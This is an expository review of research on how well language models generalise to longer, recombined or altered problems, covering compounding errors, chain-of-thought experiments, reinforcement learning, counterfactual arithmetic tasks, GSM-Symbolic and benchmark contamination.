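A network that knows the right procedure can still fail on long problems. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

p × p × … × p = pⁿ.

A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, 1,000 steps 37% of the time, and 10,000 steps 0.005% of the time. To complete 1,000 steps 90% of the time, it would have to make only about one mistake in every 9,500 steps. The number of steps can also rise very quickly with the size of a problem. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. Accuracy will then collapse suddenly as problems get larger, even if the model applies the same rule equally well at every size.

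The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which may not be true. A model that makes no mistakes on 999 problems in 1,000 and gets every step wrong on the other has an average accuracy of 99.9% per step, but it solves 99.9% of problems at any length. The formula is too optimistic if steps become less reliable as the text gets longer, or if one mistake makes the next more likely. A wrong step also does not always make the final answer wrong. In parity, two wrong switches cancel out, so after 1,000 steps at 99.9% accuracy the final answer is right about 57% of the time, although all the steps are right only 37% of the time.

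Checking changes the sum. If a model notices a share c of its mistakes and corrects them, the chance of a lasting mistake at each step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c), and the chance of success becomes

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]ⁿ.

If a model gets each step right with probability p = 99.9%, catching and correcting a share c = 90% of its errors along the way raises its success rate over 1,000 steps from 37% to about 90%. Checking only the final answer and restarting after a failure is much less efficient on long problems. Even with a perfect checker, a model would need about 2.7 attempts on average at 1,000 steps and about 22,000 at 10,000 steps. Both calculations assume that the checks are more reliable than the steps they check. A model that misunderstands a rule will probably misunderstand it again when checking, so c would be close to zero.

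### The shortest-path experiments

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, measured how much of the failure on longer problems comes from compounding errors. They trained eight-layer transformers from scratch to find shortest routes on grid maps with some connections blocked. The networks trained first on random walks over all the maps, which taught them which places were neighbours, and then on shortest routes on one map only. Given a start and an end, the network had to write the moves (north, south, east or west) without reasoning first.

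The networks found shortest routes on new maps over 90% of the time when the routes were of lengths seen in training. This is good evidence that they had learned a general method, since the new maps shared no places with the training map. Even when trained on only a fifth of the possible examples, they averaged 94% on three new maps. They did worse on routes longer than any in training.

To find out why, Tong and colleagues split each long route into two halves, both within the lengths seen in training, and gave them to the network as separate problems.

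| | Routes of 21–30 moves | Routes of 31–40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| One half alone | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Both halves, as separate problems | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| The whole route | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| The whole route, where both halves succeeded | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The chance of success on both halves is almost exactly the square of the chance on one (0.920² = 0.846), so errors on the two halves were independent, as the formula assumes. But the networks solved only 53% of the longest routes, when they would have solved about 80% if multiplied errors were the only cause. In about 70% of their failures on those routes, they could solve each half separately. Tong and colleagues call this "recursive instability", meaning that the network can't reliably keep applying its method over a longer stretch.

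Several remedies did little. Sampling ten routes and keeping the shortest raised accuracy, but it still fell steeply with length. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but never beat the best result from training on worked examples. However, the 2025 paper *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* found that, for models that read maps as images, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on long questions, while training on worked examples gave only limited gains on longer routes. The models and tasks differ so much that the two results don't directly conflict.

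Training examples slightly longer than the test problems helped most. When Tong and colleagues added a few routes of 32 and 34 moves, about 1% of the training data, success on 30-move routes rose to nearly 90%. Adding far more routes of 22 and 24 moves gave only a small gain, and adding 80-move routes made performance worse. So the networks could do the longer task, but training on shorter routes had not taught them to do it.

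The cause is harder to identify. The networks used rotary encodings, which Kazemnejad and colleagues found to be poor at new lengths. But the random walks in the first stage were much longer than any of the shortest routes, so the networks had already seen late positions, though they had not used them to plan a route. The networks also wrote no intermediate reasoning, and a model that did might behave differently. In another shortest-path study, *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, models trained on written solutions that included backtracking did better on new maps than models trained on the same amount of text containing only the most efficient solutions. Padding the solutions with arbitrary repetition did not help. The experiment tested new maps, not longer routes, but it suggests that practice in recovering from a wrong turn is useful.

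### Longer or more complex?

Arithmetic problems can be longer in different ways. Ito, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization*, point out that most tests use two numbers with more digits, while others use more numbers. They propose drawing an expression as a circuit and measuring its size (the number of connections) and its depth (the longest chain of operations). For example, (a + b) + (c + d) and ((a + b) + c) + d both have 6 connections, but the first has a depth of 2 and the second a depth of 3. A network might handle growth in one measure but not the other, since depth tests how many steps it can do in sequence and size tests how much it can do in parallel.

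Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, go further and propose to define reasoning ability itself as generalisation to more complex solutions. They call this complexity out-of-distribution generalisation. A model has it if its performance holds up on problems whose simplest solution is more complex than that of any training example. Length alone doesn't count. A long string of identical letters may need no reasoning, while a short logic puzzle may need a great deal. Their formal condition is

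K(y | x) > the largest K(y′ | x′) in the training data,

where K(y | x), the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the solution y from the problem x.

No algorithm can compute K(y | x), the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, in general, so Samiei and colleagues suggest practical substitutes, such as the number of reasoning steps. But these measure something different from K. One short program multiplies any two numbers, so K(y | x) stays below a fixed limit however many digits they have, while the number of steps keeps growing. By K, a 300-digit multiplication is hardly more complex than a 3-digit one. The number of steps, or the depth of a circuit, comes closer to what the proposal is meant to capture, but it depends on the method used. For example, x(y + z) and xy + xz are equal, but their circuits have 4 and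 6 connections.

Samiei and colleagues argue that more training data can't solve the problem, because there is always a test more complex than anything in the data, so a model needs some built-in tendency to extend its solutions as far as a problem requires. Transformers trained from scratch on counting had this tendency for that task, while the shortest-path networks needed a few longer examples for each extension. If the definition allows no loss of accuracy at any complexity, people would fail it too, since a person working without checks would make a mistake on a long enough multiplication.

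## Does training on written reasoning carry over to new kinds of problem?

The shortest-path networks wrote their routes without reasoning first. Several groups have trained models to write out their steps on artificial tasks, where the researchers controlled what the training data contained and what was new in the test.

### The "mirage" experiments

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained transformers from scratch to apply a list of operations to a string of letters. The models ranged from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. One operation, F1, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. Another, F2, moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Given APPL, F1 and F2, the model first writes NCCY and the remaining operation, F2, and then the answer, CCYN.

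Two operations, F1 and F2, can be combined into four two-step problems: F1F1, F1F2, F2F1 and F2F2. The models scored 100% on pairs they had trained on. When F1F1 was left out of training, they still wrote its intermediate step correctly every time, but got the final answer right only 0.01% of the time. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the models following F1F2, the most similar pair from training. Given APPL, for example, such a model correctly applies F1 to get NCCY, but then applies F2 and answers CCYN, when applying F1 again would give APPL.

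In that training set, F2 came second whenever F1 came first. A model could get every training answer right without reading the second operation after an F1. A person would have read it, so this failure is evidence of brittleness. But with only two operations, very little in the data pushed the models to learn to read the list. Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step models, which trained on sequences of six operations, did nearly perfectly on new sequences when the training and test sets were split at random.

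The models scored 0% on two harsher tests, but these tests are unfair. In one, a model trained only on F1F1 had to solve F1F2. F2 had never appeared in training, so the model had no way to learn what it meant.

Another experiment trained models only on F1F2 and tested them on F2F1. The models always gave the right answer despite getting the intermediate steps wrong every time, because the two operations give the same result in either order. When the researchers paired F2 with an operation that reverses the string, where order matters, accuracy on the swapped order was 0%. This shows that a model can give a right answer with wrong reasoning. It is weaker evidence on whether models can combine operations, since a model trained on a single pair can ignore the operation symbols.

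In the tests of length, models trained only on four-letter strings got 0% on strings of two, three, five and six letters, and often added or removed letters to get back to four. Models trained only on two-step problems failed on one-step and three-step problems. The false rule "write four letters" fits the first training set perfectly, and Zhou and colleagues' conditions for length generalisation exclude rules of this kind. Zhao and colleagues improved performance on new lengths by filling each training text with several strings, which gave the models some variety in length.

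To test format, the researchers randomly inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the question. Accuracy fell steadily as they changed more tokens. Changes to the letters and operations caused most of the drop, and other changes rarely mattered. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because replacing a letter removes information that the original answer depends on.

Zhao and colleagues support their conclusion with a bound on the test loss:

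test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a sampling term.

B is the largest possible loss. Δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to the same set of cases. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no case in common. Training on four-letter strings and testing on five-letter ones gives Δ = 1, so the bound is at least 2B. Since no loss can exceed B, the bound is compatible with any score on that test and doesn't predict the failures. According to a second theorem, success falls exponentially as a problem contains more new elements, but the proof assumes that each new element multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor below 1.

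With further training, models generally learned quickly to handle the new operations they had failed on, even when only about 1.5 in every 10,000 examples contained them. Zhao and colleagues regard such training as a patch that widens the range of familiar cases without giving the model an abstract ability. An equally plausible interpretation is that a model which needs so few examples already has most of the skill.

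### Were the models too small?

The blogger Sean Goedecke made the fullest reply to the paper in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* He objected that we can't conclude much about models with billions of parameters from one with about 600,000, because the ability to reason appeared only in much larger models. He also argued that applying F1 to a string is computation, not reasoning. Reasoning models try one approach, write "wait" and try another, and the letter task leaves no room for this. Finally, he objected that the paper didn't compare the models with people, who also rely on familiar templates and do badly outside their own fields.

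The last objection is weak against the F1F1 test, since a person who knew what F1 does could surely apply it twice. It is stronger against the paper's general conclusion that chain of thought is a "brittle mirage". The point about computation also limits that conclusion, though most reasoning involves carrying out a procedure correctly.

In a later version, Zhao and colleagues answered the objection about model size by fine-tuning two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same tasks. Both scored 100% on familiar pairs of operations. On new pairs of familiar operations, LLaMA scored 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, both scored 0% on one-step problems. On three-step problems, LLaMA scored 0% and Qwen 0.26%. When each token had a 5% chance of being disturbed, LLaMA's accuracy fell to 32.3% and Qwen's to 10.0%.

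So the failures don't depend on the models being tiny or trained from scratch. But these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the fine-tuning had the same lack of variety as the original training. Qwen3-14B is very likely able to move letters along the alphabet once instead of twice. It probably failed because training only on two-step problems taught it to always write two steps.

Zhao and colleagues also gave an example from a deployed Gemini model, which was asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year. It reasoned correctly that 1776 was a leap year, then concluded that the country was founded in a normal year. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered correctly when a reporter for The Decoder tried the question (*Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*). One question proves little either way, but it shows how quickly such examples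 can go out of date.

### Where written steps did carry over

A smaller model from the Qwen family succeeded at a very similar task. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on strings of six symbols and five operations (reverse, substitute, duplicate, deduplicate and rotate). They trained some models to write out every step and others to give only the answer. To keep the amount of practice equal, they prepared three training sets of about 5,000 steps each. The mixed set combined three-step problems with five-step problems that used at most two different operations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on problems of up to nine steps.

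| Training problems | Written steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| One step | No | 10.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Three steps | Yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three steps | No | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| Three and five steps | Yes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Three and five steps | No | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

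With written steps, a model trained on three-step problems solved 79% of nine-step problems. It solved 99.3% of three-step problems, so it should have solved about 0.993³ = 98% of the nine-step ones if errors were independent and every step equally reliable. Steps may have become less reliable because the list of remaining operations was longer than any in training.

Liang and colleagues then repeated the design of SCAN's "jump" test, in which one item occurs only by itself in training. They left one operation out of all the multi-step training problems but kept it in the one-step problems. With written steps, the models solved between 93.6% (when "duplicate" was left out) and 99.5% (when "reverse" was left out) of the three-step test problems. They solved between 66.7% and 87.1% of the nine-step problems, depending on the operation. Without written steps, models solved 5.5% of the nine-step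 problems when "reverse" was left out and 3.4% when "duplicate" was.

Part of the benefit came from the models writing down the current string and the remaining operations at each step. When Liang and colleagues removed this record from the training examples, average accuracy fell from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step problems but hardly changed on three-step problems.

The training data are the most likely reason that these models succeeded and Zhao and colleagues' failed. Liang and colleagues' models were trained on every operation by itself and on combinations of more than one length, so they could rarely guess the next operation without reading it. Keeping a record of the remaining operation can't explain the difference, because Zhao and colleagues' models did that too. Size can't explain it either, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen succeeded and the 14-billion-parameter one failed. However,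 the tasks and training procedures also differ, and nobody has tested both training sets on the same model.

Liang and colleagues also prove a bound that explains what written steps contribute. In simplified form, it is

error on the whole problem ≤ C × (error on step 1 + … + error on step T).

T is the number of steps, and C depends on how many tokens each step takes but not on T. The model needs training examples of each kind of step, but not of the whole problem. If the situations at a step differ from those in its training data, the bound grows by the largest difference in error that this could cause. The guarantee therefore covers new arrangements of familiar steps but not unfamiliar steps. It applies to training on worked examples, and the researchers explicitly leave out reinforcement learning.

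### What reinforcement learning on checkable answers does

The models described so far learned from worked solutions. Reasoning models also learn from their own attempts, using a program that checks the final answers. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote five solutions to each problem, and each solution earned a reward of 1 if its answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The algorithm then made a solution more probable if its reward was above the average for that problem, and less probable if it was below.

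If two of the five solutions are right, the average reward is 0.4, so the right ones score 0.6 above the average and the wrong ones 0.4 below it. If all five are wrong, every solution equals the average and the model learns nothing from the comparison. A model that solves a problem in 20% of its attempts has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts, but a model that solves it in 1% of attempts has only a 5% chance. The method is therefore good at strengthening what a model can sometimes do, but it teaches the model little when every attempt fails.

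### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning doesn't give a model new reasoning abilities. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. A single attempt will probably fail, but 100 attempts will include at least one success 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994). If training raises the 5% to 80%, the model becomes much more useful, but it could already solve the problem. If the same training lowers the success rate on another problem from 5% to 0.1%, 100 attempts will solve that one only about 10% of the time.

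Yue and colleagues found that the range of problems a model can solve often narrows as training continues. After examining the trained models' solutions, they concluded that the original models could already produce them. Six popular training algorithms performed similarly. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did extend the range.

However, the original model's ability to produce a solution is a weak limit, because a language model gives some probability to almost any text. It matters how often the solution comes up. Suppose that a problem takes 100 steps and training raises the reliability of each step from 90% to 99%. The chance of getting all 100 right rises from about 1 in 38,000 to 37%. Training has only made an existing skill more reliable, but in practice the model can now solve problems that it couldn't before. The dispute therefore depends partly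 on how many attempts a model can take for a problem to count as within its reach.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite side for training that follows a curriculum, which chooses or orders problems by difficulty. There is good reason to expect a curriculum to matter, because practice on easier problems can raise a 1% success rate on harder ones until groups of five attempts regularly contain something to reward. If so, the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may come from the usual training recipe and not from reinforcement learning in general.

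A more direct test is whether training can teach a model to combine skills it has only used separately. Yuan and colleagues (2025) showed that reinforcement learning can teach a language model to nest string-transformation functions, computing f(g(x)) from functions f and g it already knows. They call this learning new skills by composing old ones. It is a new ability in the sense of Fodor and Pylyshyn's productivity, although the model combines only functions it already knew.

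### Practising the parts or the whole

He and colleagues tested whether practising the parts of a problem is enough for a model to solve the whole. Their problems used data structures, which are ways of organising data in a computer. A part might be a single insertion, such as inserting 4 at position 2 (counting from 0) in the list [1, 2, 3] to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. A whole problem goes on to delete position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. One copy of Qwen3-4B trained only on single operations and another only on sequences of operations, with the same number of updates. Both trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and were then tested on lengths of up to 30.

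Training on single operations often improved accuracy on those operations but did little for sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The gap widened when sequences mixed insertions with deletions. As the number of switches between the two grew, the model trained on single operations stayed close to the untrained model in accuracy. The gap was widest when a problem split into branches whose results the model later had to combine. On these problems, all the models did the separate operations almost perfectly, but the model trained on single operations soon fell to nearly 0% on whole problems as they got longer. The model trained on whole problems did much better, though its accuracy also dropped sharply with length. Two other models, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, showed the same pattern on mixed sequences.

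The comparison isn't perfectly even, because a sequence contains several operations and so gives more practice per problem. The extra practice can't be the whole explanation, since the operations in the branching task were already easy. Liang and colleagues' table also shows a gap when the amount of practice was equal. Training on 5,000 single steps led to 22% on nine-step problems, while training on the same number of steps arranged in threes led to 79%.

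He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with another bound:

chance of failing a whole problem ≤ C × error rate on single operations.

Here C measures how well the single operations cover the situations that arise in whole problems. Each situation has a ratio, which is the average number of times it arises in a whole problem divided by its share of the single-operation training data, and C is the largest of these ratios. If ten-step problems contain the same mix of situations as the training data, C is 10, and an error rate of 1% on single operations guarantees that the model fails on at most 10% of whole problems. If some situation arises once per problem but makes up only 1% of the training data, C is at least 100, and the same error rate guarantees nothing. In branching problems, a model must also choose which branch to work on next. Single operations never involve this choice, so even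 perfect accuracy on them guarantees nothing about branching problems.

He and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with training on worked solutions that a program had written from templates. Training on worked solutions gave good results at the trained lengths but much worse ones on longer problems, where reinforcement learning held up better. In the shortest-path study, by contrast, reinforcement learning never beat the best result from worked examples. The networks in that study were small and wrote no reasoning, so both results may be right for their own settings.

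These experiments don't settle the argument with Yue and colleagues, because He and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy, not what the untrained model could do in very many attempts. But they do show that training on whole problems can carry over to longer ones of the same kind. A pilot test on tool use suggests this may matter in practice. Training on requests that needed one function call did not generalise well to requests that needed several, while training on multi-call requests worked for both.

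### Problems that need something new

The model of He and colleagues also performed well under some further changes, such as search trees more lopsided than those in training. It improved only modestly on problems that needed a skill not covered in training. Some of these problems used data with several dimensions instead of one, while others required recognising that a story about clinical appointments or travel between galaxies described a familiar kind of tree or graph.

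OMEGA, a mathematics test that Sun and colleagues published in 2025, separates three kinds of novelty that help to interpret these results. Exploratory problems need a known skill on a harder case, compositional problems need several known skills together, and transformative problems need a different strategy. For someone who has learned to add short lists of numbers and, separately, to recognise primes, adding a longer list would be exploratory, and adding all the primes below 200 would be compositional. Adding every whole number from 1 to a million would be transformative, because adding them one at a time is impractical. The easier strategy is to pair 1 with 1,000,000, 2 with 999,999 and so on, which gives 500,000 pairs that each sum to 1,000,001, for a total of 500,000,500,000.

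Zhao and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues as showing that language models struggle with complex mathematical problems and fail to combine or adapt their skills for new or creative tasks. But in the letter and data-structure experiments, models handled a good deal of exploratory and compositional novelty once their training included varied combinations. This may be partly because those tasks specify which operations to use, whereas in a mathematical problem the model usually has to find them itself.

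None of the letter or data-structure tasks needed a transformative step, since a fixed procedure solves each one. Goedecke's complaint about computation applies here to the successes as well as the failures. A model that correctly carries out nine listed operations has shown that it can follow a procedure of a new length, but the task did not require it to find a procedure itself.

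## Do language models still succeed when familiar problems are altered?

In the letter-string experiments, the researchers knew exactly what the models had trained on, but outsiders can't know this for many leading language models. They can instead take a kind of problem that a model solves well, change its wording, its numbers or one of its assumptions, and compare the model's scores on the two versions. If the new version is no harder, a model with a general method should do about as well on both. A lower score on the new version suggests that the model depended on something specific to the familiar one.

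### Adding in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built eleven pairs of tasks that differ in their background assumptions. They write a task as y = f_w(x), where x is the input, such as two numbers to add, and w is the set of background assumptions, such as the use of base 10. Ordinary tests change x, but Wu and colleagues changed w and called the results counterfactual tasks.

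One of these was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where a column carries over at nine instead of ten. For 45 + 38, the last column gives 5 + 8 = 13, which is one nine and 4 left over. Writing 4 and carrying 1 makes the next column 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 84 instead of the base 10 answer, 83. A model might fail only because it overlooked the instruction to use base 9, so a comprehension check tested whether it could give the next number after a given one in that base. The table gives the percentages for GPT-4, the strongest of the four models tested. Its prompt for the sums included an instruction to think step by step.

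| | Base 10 | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension check | 100 | 98 | 90 | 91 | 100 |
| Two-digit sums | 98.2 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Two-digit sums, 16 worked examples in the prompt | 99.9 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Four-digit sums | 83.4 | 24.0 | 14.6 | 8.9 | 9.1 |

On two-digit addition, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but less common. Its accuracy probably depended on how often each base occurs in the training text.

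Careless slips don't explain the whole gap. A four-digit sum has twice as many columns as a two-digit sum, so if slips in different columns were independent, the four-digit success rate should be roughly the square of the two-digit rate. This predicts 15% in base 9, which is almost exactly what GPT-4 scored, but 55% in base 16, where GPT-4 scored 9%.

Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of short Python programs, but only 24.8% when the prompt said that list indices start at 1 instead of 0. It placed objects correctly on a map 98% of the time, but 71% of the time when north and south were swapped and 9% when the map was turned upside down. On logic problems, its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the premises contradicted common sense.

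Wu and colleagues accept that the versions may not be equally hard. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. But these differences seem far too small to explain a fall from 98% to 39%. The worked examples are better evidence for the systematic view, since 16 of them closed most of the gap in every base. Models usually scored above chance on the altered tasks, and those that did better on the ordinary version generally did better on the altered one. Wu and colleagues therefore conclude that these models both reason and recite.

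On small sums this gap seems to have closed. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, solved every problem in a small test using number bases other than ten. Isolated failures remain. In *Semantic Deception* (2025), the reasoning model o3 was given a disguised version of 34825 + 6071 and worked out that it had to add, but answered 9496 instead of 40896. The paper describes this as a single data point.

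Nobody seems to have repeated the other ten tasks on 2026 models. The closest recent test is *The Illusion of What If* (2026), which tests how well models work out the long-range consequences of an imagined change in the world. Six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, fell well short of perfect scores, though they did better on scientific and technical questions. The answers are open-ended, so these scores can't be compared with accuracy on sums that have one right answer.

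### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

A familiar task can also have an unfamiliar answer. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text. From this, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that models would do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should not matter.

One task was to decode a message by moving each letter a fixed number of places back in the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the decoded message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. When it had to write a list of words in reverse order, it was right 97% of the time for probable outputs and 53% for improbable ones. Tasks also varied in how common they were. Moving letters by 13 places is over 100 times more common in internet text than moving them by 12. In one example, GPT-4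 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

A system that weighs probabilities could make such a mistake. Suppose the model is slightly unsure of each coded letter, so the letters favour the right sentence over another by only 20 to 1. If the other sentence is 100 times more common in ordinary text, the combined odds are 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong one. Favouring common sentences helps with typing errors, where the more common sentence is usually right, but it is harmful in a cipher, where the letters determine the answer.

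Reasoning models, which are trained on more than next-word prediction, can also have this weakness. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model's accuracy on the ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Answer probability also affected accuracy on the other three tasks in this part of the study, and o1-preview tended to write more reasoning before improbable answers.

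For o1-preview, the gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. Scores this high could hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was clearly better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. On ciphers with less probable answers, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

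Nobody seems to have repeated these tests on a 2026 model, so it is not known whether answer probability still has an effect. Given the results for o1-preview, accuracy near 100% on the easy versions is not enough reason to assume that the effect has gone. McCoy and colleagues suggest letting a model run code as a possible remedy. This would solve the ciphers exactly, but the program would be doing the decoding.

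### School problems with new numbers

GSM8K is a public set of school mathematics word problems. Its questions are easy to find online, so a high score may partly reflect contamination. In the first section's example, memorisation raised a model's score from 40% to 58%, so the model would score 40% on new questions of the same kind.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models and found lower scores on the new versions. They suggested that the models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

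Statistical objections soon followed. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, argued that research on language models needs confidence intervals and hypothesis tests. The concern is reasonable here because there were only 100 original questions. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, chance alone typically moves its score on 100 questions by about 4 points. Chance could also lower many models' scores together, because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easy, every model would appear to get worse on the new versions.

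Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the models with a method that allows for this. For each model they estimated

log(p / (1 − p)) = aᵢ + b·V + c·γ,

where p is the chance of a right answer, aᵢ is how easy template i is for that model, and V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original. γ measures the size of the numbers in the question, as the sum of their base-10 logarithms. For a question that contains 8, 15 and 120, γ is 0.90 + 1.18 + 2.08 = 4.16, and replacing these numbers with 18, 45 and 320 raises it to 5.41. If b is clearly below zero, the model does worse on new versions of the same problem.

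Before adjusting for number size, Długosz and colleagues found that the new versions had a statistically significant effect in only 8 of the 20 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, a difference that Mirzadeh and colleagues had not thought significant. Adjusting for number size removed the effect in four of the eight models. Changing the format of the worked examples in the prompt removed it in five of the eight, whichever of four new formats the researchers used. For two models, the only explanation they found was that the models were repeating patterns from training.

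This re-analysis weakens the original claim considerably, but it doesn't show that the drop is zero in the other 12 models. With so few original questions, a real drop of 2 or 3 points would often not be statistically significant. All 20 models also had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was recent.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) later tested three models, two of them from the older Qwen-2.5 family, and found only small drops in accuracy. With 800 questions in each condition, accuracy fell by 1.4 points on average when the models wrote out their steps and by 4.3 points when they gave only the answer. If memorised answers had produced most of the original score, the fall should have been much larger.

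This gap has closed on the strongest models. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 2026 frontier models score too high on the test for it to reveal much more. The post used 1,000 questions from the 100 templates, and its confidence intervals account for the fact that questions from the same template are not independent. It notes that this is evidence only about school arithmetic.

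### An irrelevant clause

In a second part of the GSM-Symbolic study, the researchers added to each question a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. Suppose Maya picks 30 apples on Monday and 20 on Tuesday, and the question is how many she has to sell. Adding "six of Tuesday's apples were small" leaves the answer at 50, but a model that turns every number into an operation might subtract 6 and answer 44. According to *GSM-Symbolic*, such clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine this part, but chance could hardly explain so large a drop.

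Ambiguous wording could make 44 a sensible answer. If the clause were "six of Tuesday's apples were bruised", for example, Maya might not sell the bruised fruit. A similar problem arose in an earlier study, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023). In one question about a woman called Kim, the added sentence mentioned her mother, so it was no longer clear who "she" was. The researchers reworded such questions so that the original answer was still right.

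*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested this explanation by classifying the added clauses as ambiguous or not. The 2026 models' errors were concentrated on the ambiguous clauses, and the models had no trouble with clauses that were clearly irrelevant. If an extra number were enough to mislead them, they would have failed on both kinds. The result depends on someone's judgement of which clauses are ambiguous, but it is good evidence that most of the remaining drop is due to ambiguity in the questions.

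The ambiguity of these clauses does not show that older models handled irrelevant details equally well. *BanglaMATH* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 on school problems in Bangla, adding irrelevant sentences that each contained one number. Two such sentences lowered both models' accuracy by about 20%, and in the paper's examples the models used the extra numbers in their reasoning. Repeating the test with 2026 models would be useful, since their success on the English clauses may not carry over to a language with less training text.

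### A puzzle about brothers and sisters

The GSM-Symbolic drops were mostly small, but *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger ones with a single puzzle. A girl called Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

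The researchers made four versions that differed only in the numbers, all of them 7 or less, and gave each version to each model at least 30 times. Most models were right less than 40% of the time overall. GPT-4 averaged 48%, but its scores ranged from nearly 0% on one version to nearly 100% on another. It tried each version 60 times, which leaves a typical chance error of at most about 6 points, so luck can't explain the difference. The difference remained when the model was asked to think carefully.

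The models may have failed because they lacked a basic skill, such as reading the numbers or understanding family relationships. To test this, the researchers kept the first sentence and changed the question. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M), and how many girls there are in total (M + 1). Models that had scored near zero on the original puzzle did well on these, and the variation between versions mostly disappeared. So the models had the basic skills but often failed to combine them, and their success depended on the particular numbers used, which should not have mattered.

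Ambiguity is unlikely to explain the variation. Alice's brother might have half-sisters, but this would apply equally to all four versions. The variation also remained when the researchers wrote a version about male and female friends and added a sentence to exclude other interpretations.

The puzzle also became a test of contamination. Nezhurina and colleagues published it in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June, solved nearly every version, including one about Bob instead of Alice. But it did badly on a very similar puzzle with both Alice and Bob in it, which the researchers had not yet published. They suspected that the original had entered Claude's training data. To test whether this could cause the same pattern, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored near zero, on examples of the original puzzle. Its accuracy rose to nearly 100% on most versions of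 the original and on the Bob version, but stayed low on the puzzle with both names. This shows that contamination could produce Claude's pattern of results, though it does not prove that it did.

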